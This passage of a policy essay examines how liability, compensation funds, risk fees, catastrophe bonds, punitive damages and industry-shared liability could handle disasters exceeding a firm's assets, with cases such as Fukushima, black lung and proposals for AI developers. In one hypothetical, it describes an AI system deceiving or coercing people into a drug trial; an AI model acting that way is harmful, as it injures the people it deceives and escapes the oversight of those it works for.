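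The loss of political pressure could matter much more. In this example, the firm's own money gives it less than half of the incentive it needs, so society depends on a safety rule to get the precaution. If expecting full compensation made voters care less about safety, and this cut the chance of such a rule by ten percentage points, the expected cost would be $50 million a year for one firm. But a government that has promised to pay $80 billion has a strong financial reason to regulate, and a finance ministry is better organised than thousands of people who don't yet know they will be victims. I expect this incentive to outweigh the lost political pressure only if the promise appears as a cost in the budget before an accident, because otherwise the government can ignore the liability until it has to pay.

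### What decoupling can still do

Decoupling can't make a firm pay more than it has, a limit that also applies in Polinsky and Che's model, but it can change which events cost the firm money. The economists Tracy Lewis and David Sappington examined this possibility in their 1999 paper *Using Decoupling and Deep Pockets to Mitigate Judgment-Proof Problems*. The "deep pockets" are richer parties who could share the liability.

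The most obvious way to strengthen the firm's incentive is to charge it more than the harm it causes in smaller accidents. Suppose the carelessness that can cause a $100 billion accident also produces a 10% chance each year of a $1 billion accident, and that the same $500 million precaution halves both risks. If the firm pays $1 billion after each smaller accident, the precaution saves it another $50 million a year, for a total of $250 million, which is less than the precaution costs. If the firm pays $7 billion instead, the precaution saves it $350 million on smaller accidents and $200 million on the catastrophe, so the firm takes it. The victims of the smaller accident still receive $1 billion, and the state keeps the other $6 billion, which it could set aside for a catastrophe.

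A high charge for small accidents can weaken a firm's incentive to take precautions that turn large accidents into small ones. Suppose a containment system would reduce a $100 billion accident to a $1 billion one. It would save the firm $19 billion with an ordinary charge, but only $13 billion with the $7 billion charge. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) makes a similar objection to punitive damages, which increase the penalty for accidents a firm can afford, even though society would prefer those accidents to the ones it can't. To avoid this problem, a regulator would have to lower the charge for a firm that had prevented a worse accident. Like a damage multiplier, the high charge would also encourage the firm to hide small accidents.

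Making a richer party share the liability avoids these problems if that party controls the firm. If a parent company has to pay up to $40 billion of what the firm can't, the two together can lose $60 billion. The precaution then saves them $600 million a year, and the parent can order the firm to take it. But outside investors who can't see what happens at the plant will demand a higher return to cover their own liability, which leaves the firm's managers and owners with less to lose.

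### Firms that arrange to own less

This section has so far treated the firm's assets as fixed, but a firm can influence how much it owns when the claims arrive. Lynn LoPucki's *The Death of Liability* (1996) compares the liability system to a poker game in which players can lose only the chips they put in the pot, but can win without putting any in. A firm can limit what it stands to lose, for example by borrowing against its assets or by putting its dangerous operations in a subsidiary that owns very little.

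New York taxi owners did both. In the 1990s a taxi licence (a "medallion") was worth about $275,000, and most cabs had minimal insurance. Injured pedestrians who won in court often found that the owner had already pledged the medallion to a lender. Owners of large fleets split them into companies with two or three medallions each, so someone injured by one cab couldn't collect from the other companies. Che and Spier also cite the French oil company Elf Aquitaine. After a spill in the Gulf of Mexico, it decided to give up ownership of its oil before shipping it to American refineries.

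Steven Schwarcz, a legal scholar, doubts that such techniques are common among companies dealing at arm's length. A company that sells an asset for cash has just as much to pay victims with until it gives the cash to shareholders, which brings taxes, bad publicity and possible legal liability. The evidence on how firms respond is mixed. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins attributed a 20% rise in the number of small American corporations between 1967 and 1980 to large companies moving risky work into small firms. A later study found that the oil industry became more integrated overall as its liability grew. NAM's dividends in Groningen suggest that a firm with large known liabilities will sometimes pay out cash openly.

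The economists Che and Spier ask which ranking of creditors makes a firm most careful. In their example, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a taxi medallion and will earn another $200 from the business. The taxi may injure someone, causing $1,000 of harm. Driving carefully costs the entrepreneur $18 in effort and cuts the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%.

If the lender has first claim on the medallion, it takes no risk and charges no interest. The entrepreneur has $200 to lose, so careful driving saves $20 and is worth the effort. If the victim ranks first instead, the lender loses its $300 after an accident and must charge about 11% to break even, even if it expects careful driving. The entrepreneur now owes $333 and has only $167 to lose. Careful driving saves less than $17, so the entrepreneur no longer takes care.

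But a lender with first claim will also lend against the $200 of future earnings. The entrepreneur can borrow $500, spend the extra $200 immediately, and have nothing left to lose. Che and Spier therefore propose a "Limited Seniority Rule", under which lenders rank ahead of victims only up to the amount the business needs, and behind them for anything more.

| Rule | Most the entrepreneur can lose in an accident | Is careful driving worth $18? | Victim receives |
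|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders rank first, with no limit | Nothing | No | Nothing |
| Lenders rank first for $300 only | $200 | Yes | $200 |
| Victims rank first | $167 | No | $500 |
| Victims rank first and the lender pays the rest | $111 | No | $1,000 |

The safest rule in the table leaves the victim $800 short, which would be hard to defend in an ordinary liability system. A fund could pay the victim that $800 without changing the entrepreneur's incentive. Decoupling would let legislators rank creditors in the order that best promotes safety, and compensate victims separately.

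The result depends on how well lenders can monitor the firm. Che and Spier find that making the lender fully liable gives the best outcome when monitoring is accurate. The taxi lender can't watch the driver, so it can only charge more. Banks that lend to a large industrial firm probably fall between these two cases. They can check whether a containment system exists, but they will struggle to tell whether managers take warnings seriously.

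### Fukushima and TEPCO

Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable, without limit, for the harm it causes. In March 2011, a tsunami hit Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima No. 1 plant, and three reactors melted down. At the time, the law required TEPCO to carry only ¥120 billion of financial cover for the site. The stock market had valued the whole company at roughly ¥3.5 trillion just before the accident. TEPCO's latest estimate of the compensation it will owe is ¥13.8 trillion, excluding the cost of dismantling the reactors.

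Although the charge on TEPCO was unlimited in law, the company therefore stood to lose only a fraction of the cost of the harm. In 2008 its engineers received an estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, far above its defences, and managers put off acting on it. The liability rule's wording implied a stronger incentive to build a higher wall than the managers actually had, though nobody can show that they would have built one if TEPCO had been able to pay for all the harm.

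In 2011 the government created a state facility to supply TEPCO with money for victims. The government gives the facility bonds, which the facility can cash when TEPCO needs to pay claims, and TEPCO pays the victims itself. The company formally receives grants, not loans. It has no repayment schedule and instead pays the facility a contribution each year. The facility passes its profits to the treasury until the state has its money back.

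*東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports figures that Japan's Board of Audit published in November 2026. By March 2026 TEPCO had paid ¥11.7 trillion in compensation. About ¥7.9 trillion went to evacuees, businesses and other victims, and the rest to decontamination and the storage of contaminated soil. The state had supplied ¥11.5 trillion of the total and, after 15 years, had received ¥3.6 trillion back, or 31%. TEPCO itself has repaid less than that, because other nuclear companies provide about two-thirds of a general contribution of ¥195 billion a year, and some of the returned money comes from the state's own budget for soil storage.

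TEPCO alone also pays a special contribution. The facility takes the company's results into account when it sets the amount each year, so the contribution was zero for the 2022 fiscal year, when TEPCO made a loss, then ¥230 billion, ¥70 billion and ¥40 billion in the following three. The auditors asked the facility to explain its reasons whenever it doesn't charge one.

The state will recover its money by fiscal 2050 if special contributions increase as planned and the facility makes a ¥4 trillion profit on its TEPCO shares, which would require an average sale price of ¥1,500. The shares averaged ¥615 in fiscal 2025. If the share price and the special contribution stay at that year's level, recovery will take until fiscal 2065, 54 years after the accident. Both estimates rest on the auditors' assumption that the state will eventually supply ¥15.4 trillion. TEPCO's own contributions would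 cover about a third of that, ¥5.1 trillion in the first case and ¥5.6 trillion in the second.

The government finances the scheme with one-year bank loans, which stood at ¥7.9 trillion in fiscal 2025, and taxpayers, not TEPCO, pay the interest through the general budget. The interest was small while Japanese rates were close to zero, totaling ¥51 billion by March 2026. At that month's average rate of about 1.3%, the auditors estimated that it would be ¥102 billion a year. TEPCO's general and special contributions for fiscal 2025 were about ¥108 billion, which would barely cover a year's interest at that rate.

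TEPCO's shareholders lost heavily but kept their shares, whereas in an ordinary bankruptcy they would probably have lost everything. The facility bought ¥1 trillion of new shares in 2012, which gave it more than half of the votes. TEPCO stopped paying dividends, and its share price is still about 70% below its pre-accident level of just over ¥2,000.

Lenders did much better. TEPCO's banks went on lending and didn't have to write off their loans, and its bondholders were paid in full. A lender to another nuclear company could reasonably conclude that it had little need to worry about reactor safety. But the government had a reason to avoid bankruptcy, because Japanese law gave holders of electricity company bonds priority over most other creditors, including the victims. Letting TEPCO fail would have punished the banks and shareholders, but it could have left the evacuees with little unless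 the state paid them directly, as a fund would.

In the end, the courts held nobody else responsible for the shortfall. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable for the accident, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). The next month a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion, far more than they could afford, but an appeal court overturned the order in 2025.

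TEPCO's ability to pay has been getting worse. According to its joint business plan with the facility, *第五次総合特別事業計画* (2026), TEPCO is supposed to find about ¥500 billion a year for compensation and decommissioning, but it averaged ¥427 billion from fiscal 2017 to 2024. It has spent more cash than it earned every year since fiscal 2018, and the plan concedes that restarting two reactors at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant would not solve the problem. TEPCO's *FY2025 Financial Results* (2026) show an ordinary profit of ¥417 billion for the year to March 2026, but more than ¥900 billion of decommissioning charges turned this into a net loss of ¥454 billion, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss* (2026).

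TEPCO now wants outside investors, and on 4 December 2026 Jiji Press reported in *TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz* (2026) that the company was considering a new holding company for its non-nuclear businesses, in which outsiders could own more than half. This could raise money that TEPCO can't raise alone, but it could also put the most profitable assets beyond the reach of the Fukushima liabilities, much as a taxi owner can shield assets by splitting up a fleet. The state can prevent this more easily than a pedestrian injured by a taxi can, because the facility must approve any reorganisation and the business plan requires partners to keep money flowing to Fukushima. TEPCO is also considering a "golden share" that would let the government veto major decisions such as asset sales.

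The state has a conflict of interest, even if its safety regulator is formally independent, because it regulates TEPCO's reactors while depending on their profits to recover its own money. It needs TEPCO's share price to more than double, and the company's financial forecasts assume that the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactors run.

### The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund

Coal miners who breathe in dust for years can develop black lung, an incurable disease that often appears long after they leave the mine. Under American law, the mining company responsible must pay a disabled miner's monthly benefits and medical costs. If the company has gone bankrupt or no longer exists, the federal Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays instead. A tax on coal funds it, and it borrows from the Treasury when the tax isn't enough.

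Congress anticipated that mining companies might fail. An operator must either buy insurance or get the Department of Labor's permission to insure itself, and a self-insured operator must post collateral that the government can use if the operator stops paying. The fund can also seek repayment from the operator, backed by a claim on the operator's property that bankruptcy law treats like a tax debt. On paper, this puts the fund in a stronger position than most of the funds described so far.

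In February 2020, the Government Accountability Office reported on three self-insured operators that had filed for bankruptcy between 2014 and 2016. The table shows the collateral the department held and its estimate of the benefits the fund would have to pay in the operators' place.

| Operator | Collateral | Benefits passed to the fund | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Natural Resources | $12 million | $494 million | 2.4% |
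| Patriot Coal | $15 million | $230 million | 6.5% |
| James River Coal | $0.4 million | $141 million | 0.3% |
| All three | $27.4 million | $865 million | 3.2% |

The auditors put much of the blame on the Department of Labor, which had not estimated future benefits when it set the collateral, had not regularly checked whether the amount was still adequate, and had not always withdrawn permission to self-insure from operators that no longer deserved it. When a commercially insured operator went bankrupt, its insurer still had to pay. An insurer has to estimate future claims because its own money is at stake, but officials who asked for too little collateral lost nothing themselves.

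Patriot Coal's history also shows how a company can separate liabilities from the assets that might have paid for them. Peabody Energy, a much larger coal company, created Patriot in 2007 by spinning off some of its mines, along with large health-care obligations to retired miners. Miners who had worked for Peabody then relied on Patriot to meet those obligations. Patriot went bankrupt in 2012 and again in 2015. The miners' union accused Peabody of designing Patriot to fail, which Peabody denied.

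A Department of Labor rule issued in December 2024, and effective the next month, requires a self-insured operator to post collateral equal to 100% of its projected black lung liabilities. The department had first proposed 120%. With full collateral, the operator pays for the disease even if it later fails, and since lower dust levels mean fewer future claims, it has a reason to control dust now. The requirement is expensive because operators must tie up money or pay a bank or insurer to guarantee the liabilities, and the collateral will fall short if the projections are too low.

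Full collateral is feasible for black lung because the disease is common enough for an actuary to estimate how many of an operator's miners will become ill, and the liabilities build up over decades. Most operators can afford to guarantee the estimated amount while they are still in business. The firm with $20 billion of assets could not post full collateral for a $100 billion accident, even if everyone agreed on how likely it was.

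## Can the money be collected before the accident, or from the whole industry?

A firm with $20 billion can't pay for a $100 billion accident, but it may be able to pay every year for the risk of causing one. Governments could also make firms set money aside in advance, charge them extra for smaller accidents, or bill the rest of the industry for what a failed firm can't pay. Most of these designs require someone to distinguish careful firms from careless ones before an accident happens.

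### A fee for risk

The simplest fee is the yearly probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. The firm in the previous example has a 2% chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident and can cut it to 1% by spending $500 million a year. A fee for the whole risk would be $2 billion a year without the precaution and $1 billion with it. The precaution would therefore save the firm twice what it costs, even though the firm could never pay $100 billion.

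If the firm is also liable for the accident, it already stands to lose its $20 billion, so the fee should cover only the other $80 billion. The table compares this fee with a flat one. Each total includes expected liability, the fee and any spending on the precaution.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with the precaution | Does the firm take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
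| Liability only | $400 million | $700 million | No |
| Liability and a flat fee of $1.2 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.9 billion | No |
| Liability and a fee for the risk above $20 billion | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes |

The flat fee raises $1.2 billion a year, but the firm pays it whether or not it takes the precaution, so the precaution still costs the firm $300 million more than it saves the firm. A flat fee can affect whether the firm operates at all. This one would close the business in the previous section that earned $1 billion a year and cost society more than that.

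The fee can make the firm careful without being exact. It has to fall by more than $300 million when the firm takes the precaution, and an accurate fee would fall by $800 million. An agency that noticed only half of the improvement would still cut the fee by $400 million, which is enough.

A correct fee also doesn't guarantee that the fund can pay. Ignoring interest, a careful firm paying $800 million a year would take a century to contribute $80 billion, but the accident could happen in the third year. The state would then have to borrow most of the money for the victims.

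### Viscusi and Zeckhauser's two tiers

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, proposed this combination of liability and a fee after the Deepwater Horizon spill. The company holding the drilling lease would be strictly liable for all direct losses, with no cap and no punitive damages. Before drilling in deep water, it would have to show that it could pay for a spill of that size, perhaps $20 billion, counting insurance and its partners' contributions. It would also pay a yearly tax equal to the expected losses above that amount.

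The tax weakens Shavell's objection that asset requirements keep out firms that ought to operate. Even if the worst possible spill caused $200 billion of harm, a company would need only $20 billion in assets and would pay for the remaining risk through the tax while it operated. Smaller companies would still have to stay out or find insurance, which Viscusi and Zeckhauser accept. The law at the time required proof of no more than $150 million.

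Under this proposal, only the leaseholder would be liable, because dividing the blame is so hard. For example, BP, Halliburton and Transocean all made mistakes that contributed to the Deepwater Horizon spill. The leaseholder could recover money from its contractors if their contracts allowed it, so it would have a reason to choose them carefully and check their work. Obeying the safety rules would not reduce what the leaseholder owed.

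The tax is the hardest part to get right. Disaster losses follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which the largest loss on record may be three or even ten times the second largest. Suppose we estimate from past spills a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $50 billion spill. The annual tax on the $30 billion above the first tier would be $30 million. If there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $200 billion spill, the tax should be $210 million, seven times as much, but there may be no record of a spill that large.

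The problem is worse because people may hardly notice a tenfold reduction in a very small risk, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser note. An official who treats both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 as "very unlikely" will charge the same tax for each, making it a flat fee.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser prefer strict liability partly because outsiders, including the government, struggle to judge how carefully a company drills. But the proposed tax rewards care, so the government would have to make much the same judgement and put a number on it.

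### Trout's indemnity programme

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that any developer training an AI model above a certain size should have to join a government indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run. To set the fee, a government agency would estimate how much harm each type of disaster would do. A survey of experts, including the firms paying the fee, would provide estimates of how likely each type is, and would be repeated perhaps once a year.

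Trout contrasts this with the fees the US government once charged nuclear operators for indemnity. Each fee was a plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number, so an operator could pay less only by designing a smaller plant. But Trout also recommends basing the AI fee on "effective compute", the computation used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the method. A fee based on effective compute alone would have the same defect, because a developer could lower it by training a smaller model but not by testing the model more thoroughly.

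One of Trout's sample questions has this problem too. It is about how likely a given disaster is from an AI trained with a given amount of compute, regardless of who trained it or how. Trout also mentions setting a separate fee for each developer, which would reward care if the survey covered each developer's precautions. The independent experts would then need to know what those precautions were.

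The programme would use some of its revenue to match developers' contributions to safety research. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million, because projects with more contributors get more public money. The research might reduce the risk, but money spent on it isn't available for victims. An accident that killed everyone would leave no one to compensate, so the fee's only purpose would be to prevent it.

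### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Developers have an obvious reason to understate their own risks. Trout's answer is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method of paying people for honest answers that Drazen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, published in 2004. Each expert answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how everyone else will answer it. An expert who chooses answer k then receives this score:

ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ)

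Here x̄ₖ is the share of experts who chose answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the experts' predictions of that share. The first term is positive when an answer is more common than the experts predicted. In the second term, yⱼ is the expert's own prediction of the share choosing answer j, and α sets how much accurate predictions count. That term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

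Suppose 100 experts say whether the yearly chance of a disaster is at least 1% or below 1%. Thirty choose "at least 1%" and predict that 25% of the group will agree with them. The other 70 choose "below 1%" and predict that only 12% will choose the higher answer. The geometric means of the predictions are about 15% for "at least 1%" and 84% for "below 1%". With α set to 1, the scores are:

| | Experts who chose "at least 1%" | Experts who chose "below 1%" |
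|---|---|---|
| Score for the answer | +0.70 | −0.18 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Total | +0.69 | −0.30 |

The minority scores better because its answer was more common than the experts had predicted. Scoring answers this way encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen worrying test results, for example, will expect others to have seen them too. Before the answers are counted, an expert in the worried group expects an honest answer to score about +0.55 and a false one −0.12. An expert in the other group also expects to do better by being honest, but the difference is smaller, with +0.02 for an honest answer and −0.09 for a false one.

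These differences are small compared with what a developer could save by lying. If a false answer would cut a worried developer's fee by $10 million, the government would have to pay about $15 million per point to make honesty worthwhile. Trout suggests either raising the payments dramatically or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Ignoring them is much cheaper, but the developer could then gain by exaggerating its rivals' risks, which would raise their fees.

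Developers could also agree to understate one another's risks. Trout proposes fining developers that do this, rewarding whistleblowers, and making sure that most of the experts have no stake in the result.

### Shared mistakes and thin data

The method cannot detect a mistake that all the experts share. Suppose the true chance of an $80 billion loss is 1 in 100, but the experts all rely on the same flawed safety test and believe it is 1 in 1,000. They answer honestly and predict one another's answers well, so none of them loses points, but the fee is $80 million when it should be $800 million.

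Shared information can also weaken the reward for honesty. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies Prelec's method to chatbots, notes that the gap between honest and deceptive scores shrinks towards zero when people already know how common each answer is. This helps explain why Trout would ban developers from polling experts just before the official survey. But last year's official survey would provide much the same information. If the government kept the results secret, developers wouldn't know which risks to reduce in order to pay less.

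Honesty is also not the same as knowledge. Where there have been no disasters to study, honest experts may divide between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and the fee could differ tenfold depending on how the agency combines their answers. Prelec's proof also assumes a large group of people who would all hold the same beliefs if they had seen the same evidence, according to *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016). Experts on AI catastrophes disagree about much more than the evidence, and few people outside a company know its safeguards well. (There are versions of the method for very small groups.)

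*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and concluded that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend them for policy yet. Most experiments with the Bayesian Truth Serum didn't explain the scoring and only told people that honest answers would earn the most. This message worked well. In one experiment, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings, but those who really had to donate gave 44%. People who received the message said they would donate 47%.

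In another experiment by Ray Weaver and Prelec, people saw their scores without receiving the message and still became more accurate. Trout cites this study as support. It is some evidence for the scoring rule, but the participants were answering survey questions for small sums. A developer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake would hire statisticians to look for weaknesses in the formula.

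Lehmann points out that comparing answers with real outcomes works better when the outcomes will be known. The survey could therefore include questions about smaller incidents in the coming year and give more weight to experts who predicted them well. This would expose some shared mistakes, though it would not prove that those experts were right about catastrophes.

Insurers have other ways to cope with thin data. Trout and colleagues suggest using performance tests of AI systems when setting prices, because the technology changes too fast for past losses to be a good guide. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes scenario exercises like those in the US terrorism insurance programme, in which insurers estimate the total losses from an imagined attack. Such exercises are more useful for estimating the size of a loss than its likelihood.

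### Locking money away

Compulsory insurance leaves the pricing to a company that will lose money if it underestimates the risk. Trout would limit the requirement to catastrophic risks and have the cover come from either a specialised insurer or a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. A developer could not meet the requirement through a "pure captive", an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else. A developer that puts $1 billion of its own money into a captive can lose no more in an accident than it could before.

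The same is true of collateral. A firm with $20 billion that sets aside $10 billion still has only $20 billion to lose. But it can't pledge the $10 billion to a bank or pay it to shareholders when trouble approaches, so collateral keeps the firm's incentive to take care from shrinking. The incentive grows only if outsiders put up the money and charge the firm less when it is safer.

Catastrophe bonds are one way to raise money from outside investors. Investors buy the bond, and a separate legal entity holds their money in safe assets. The firm pays the investors a yearly return. If a specified disaster happens, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that amount. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

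AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes bonds for AI disasters whose return depends on an independent index of each developer's safety. It assumes investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year but demand a return of 10% to 14% because nobody knows the true risk. Five developers each paying about $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover.

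That would help in a small disaster but would cover less than 1% of an $80 billion shortfall. The incentive would also be small. If a developer could halve its payments by halving its risk, it would save $5 million a year, whereas leading developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety, according to the proposal. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. At a return of 10% to 14%, covering the whole $80 billion shortfall would cost $8 billion to $11.2 billion a year.

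The event that releases the money also affects the incentive:

- Waiting for a court to award damages identifies the firm at fault, but victims may wait years.
- A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources, allows quick payment. But the event might happen without a disaster, or a disaster might happen without the event.
- Paying when total AI losses across the industry pass a threshold avoids arguments about which firm caused them. It also spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness over all of them.

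AI Frontiers suggests putting the money in escrow after a measurable event and paying it out once a court confirms liability. Escrow protects the money but doesn't get it to victims any sooner, so a public fund would still have to pay them in the meantime.

A bond can also weaken a firm's incentive to be careful if the bond pays before the firm does. Suppose a $5 billion bond covers the first $5 billion of a $10 billion accident. The firm then pays $5 billion instead of $10 billion, and it stays as careful as before only if the return on the bond reflects the firm's own safety. If the firm can't pay for the whole accident, it would be better for the bond to pay only after the firm's own money has run out.

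### Charging for near misses

Another option is to wait for smaller accidents and charge much more than the harm they cause, like the $7 billion charge for a $1 billion accident in the previous section. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants American courts to do this to AI developers through punitive damages.

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer had released a system whose behaviour it couldn't predict, and it was lucky that the consequences were limited. On top of compensation, it would pay for the catastrophic risk it had taken. A patient's punitive damages would be

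S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. C_P is the patient's own compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm that the system could be expected to do. E_P measures how closely this type of injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. E_P equals 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure across all compensable harm.

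Suppose N is $1 billion, C_T is $50 million, and a patient's compensation is $1 million. If the injury's link to the catastrophic risk is average, the punitive damages are $20 million, and if the link is half as strong, they are $10 million. A developer that prevents this type of injury without making a catastrophe less likely doesn't reduce its total punitive damages, unless it prevents every compensable injury.

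Courts would have to estimate C_T carefully. Weil defines it as expected harm, but then suggests that courts can estimate it from the harm the system has actually done, which can be very different. Suppose the system had a 10% chance of doing $50 million of harm. C_T is then $5 million, and the developer should pay $10 billion in punitive damages if the harm happens. Its expected payment is $1 billion, which is equal to N. If the court instead uses the actual $50 million as C_T, the developer pays $1 billion if the harm happens, and its expected payment is only $100 million.

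Large awards would also face constitutional limits. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. The patient in the example receives twenty times the compensation. Trout raises this objection and adds that juries' estimates would be erratic, so a developer might benefit more from spending on lawyers than on safety.

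Even with punitive damages, a court can't collect more than a firm owns. In Weil's example, an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If each of about 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, the expected harm is $80 billion, four times what the firm in the running example owns. A firm that can't afford to pay that amount as a fee in advance can't train the system, but if it faces the same amount in punitive damages instead, it can train the system anyway and go bankrupt later.

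A developer might also suppress small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one. Weil accepts this in a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and says this is why the formula needs to give so much weight to the link between the injury and the catastrophe. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil also concedes that liability works poorly for catastrophes that are unlikely to produce any warning. Punitive damages could supplement a fee for those risks but couldn't replace it.

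The formula gives a patient who lost $1 million $21 million in total. A legislature could decouple what the defendant pays from what the patient receives, as several states already do with punitive damages. The patient would get enough to make suing worthwhile, and the rest would go into a fund for victims of a larger accident.

### Price-Anderson's retrospective premiums

The US Price-Anderson Act has a different way of finding money that one firm doesn't have. After a large nuclear accident, every reactor operator in the country owes a retrospective premium. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these amounts for a single accident:

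| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Operators, up to $158.0 million for each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge | Operators, up to about $7.9 million more for each reactor | About $750 million |
| Losses above these | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

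The total of about $16.3 billion is higher than the total you would get from Trout and colleagues' earlier figures. The last layer is less certain than a normal backstop because the Act caps the industry's liability but doesn't specify where further money would come from, and Congress would have to approve it. The limit for an accident like Fukushima, with releases from three reactors, would be $47.8 billion, while media reports put the damage to the public at Fukushima above $90 billion.

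Operators keep the money for retrospective premiums until an accident happens, which makes the system cheap to run. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for the private insurance at about $1.5 million per site in 2025. But operators pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in retrospective premiums each year, so collecting the full amount could take almost seven years. No American accident has used up the private insurance, so no operator has ever had to pay a retrospective premium. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million.

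The retrospective premiums do little to reward care because operators owe the same amount for every reactor, including the one that had the accident. Suppose a company owns one reactor with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that would use up all the layers of coverage. Halving that chance would save insurers and operators an average of about $815,000 a year, but only about $8,300 of that, or 1%, would come from the company's own retrospective premiums.

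It would also have little financial reason to watch other operators. An accident at another operator's reactor would cost it at most $166 million, so halving that risk would be worth the same $8,300 a year to it.

American operators do watch one another, though. After Three Mile Island they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect its members' plants. According to Viscusi and Zeckhauser, the accident effectively stopped nuclear plant construction in the United States for decades, even though its radiation was expected to cause less than one death. Every operator therefore had reason to fear what another accident would do to the whole industry, and that is probably a stronger reason for the inspections than shared premiums.

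### Friedman's shared liability for AI developers

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if an AI developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other leading developers should have to cover the rest. This would give developers a much larger stake in one another's safety. The proposal is modeled on American insurance guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers help pay a failed insurer's customers.

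Friedman argues that developers would then monitor and discipline one another. They might share safety tools, agree on minimum standards and outside audits, or form a mutual insurer that charges riskier members more. They know more about the technology than regulators do and can act faster.

Suppose there are five developers like the firm in the running example, each with $20 billion and each deciding whether to take the $500 million precaution. If one causes a $100 billion accident, it loses its $20 billion and the other four pay $20 billion each. A developer that takes the precaution saves itself and each of the others an average of $200 million a year, for a total of $1 billion.

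A developer acting alone still declines the precaution, because it would spend $500 million to save $200 million. But if all five agree to take it, each spends $500 million and saves $1 billion. Shared liability therefore makes a safety agreement worth $500 million a year to each developer. The developers have a much stronger reason to monitor each other than the nuclear operators do, because there are only five of them and each could lose everything it owns.

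The agreement needs enforcement, since a developer that signs it and secretly skips the precaution ends up $300 million better off. Checking would mean giving rivals or auditors access to unreleased models and training methods, which developers guard closely. Competition law could be another obstacle. Friedman proposes an explicit exemption, but companies allowed to agree on safety standards could also use those standards to keep out new competitors.

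Friedman considers whether developers would become less careful if rivals paid part of the cost of their accidents. Rivals would normally pay only after the responsible developer had run out of money, so it would have as much to lose as before. Friedman also considers exceptions for a developer whose survival might make the industry safer. Each exception would reduce what the developer had to lose, and a government might find it hard to refuse one to a large company.

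The more serious objection is that careful developers would pay for careless ones. In the example, a developer that had taken every precaution would still lose its entire $20 billion because of a rival's accident. It might even have less than $20 billion by then, since a disaster large enough to trigger such a payment would probably lower the value of AI companies. AI Frontiers raises this problem for its bonds.

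Friedman would have riskier developers pay a larger share of the bill, using a formula that might include computing power, the size of their models and revenue from AI. These mostly measure size, so a large, careful company could owe more than a small, reckless one, and neither could reduce its share by improving its safeguards. A formula that measured care would need the same information as a risk-priced fee.

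Even an accurate formula wouldn't fully protect the careful company. If it owed half as much as each of the other three survivors, its share of the $80 billion would fall from $20 billion to $11.4 billion. The others would each owe almost $23 billion, which is more than they have, so about $8.6 billion would go unpaid.

A new company with $100 million could expose the other developers to a bill for almost the whole $100 billion while risking very little itself. They would reasonably want the power to inspect or exclude it, but that would let established companies decide who could compete with them. A regulator could decide instead, or require the newcomer to have a minimum amount of outside insurance before it joined.

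Charging careful developers for a rival's accident is easier to defend if taxpayers would otherwise pay, since taxpayers are also innocent and much less able to inspect a developer. If a government can estimate each developer's risk, it is fairer to charge the careless ones in advance. Pooling the cost across the industry is more useful when the government can't estimate those risks but the developers can. The government should then cap each company's payments, since bankrupting every careful developer after one accident would leave nobody to pay for the next.

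## Would such a fund work for harm caused by frontier AI?
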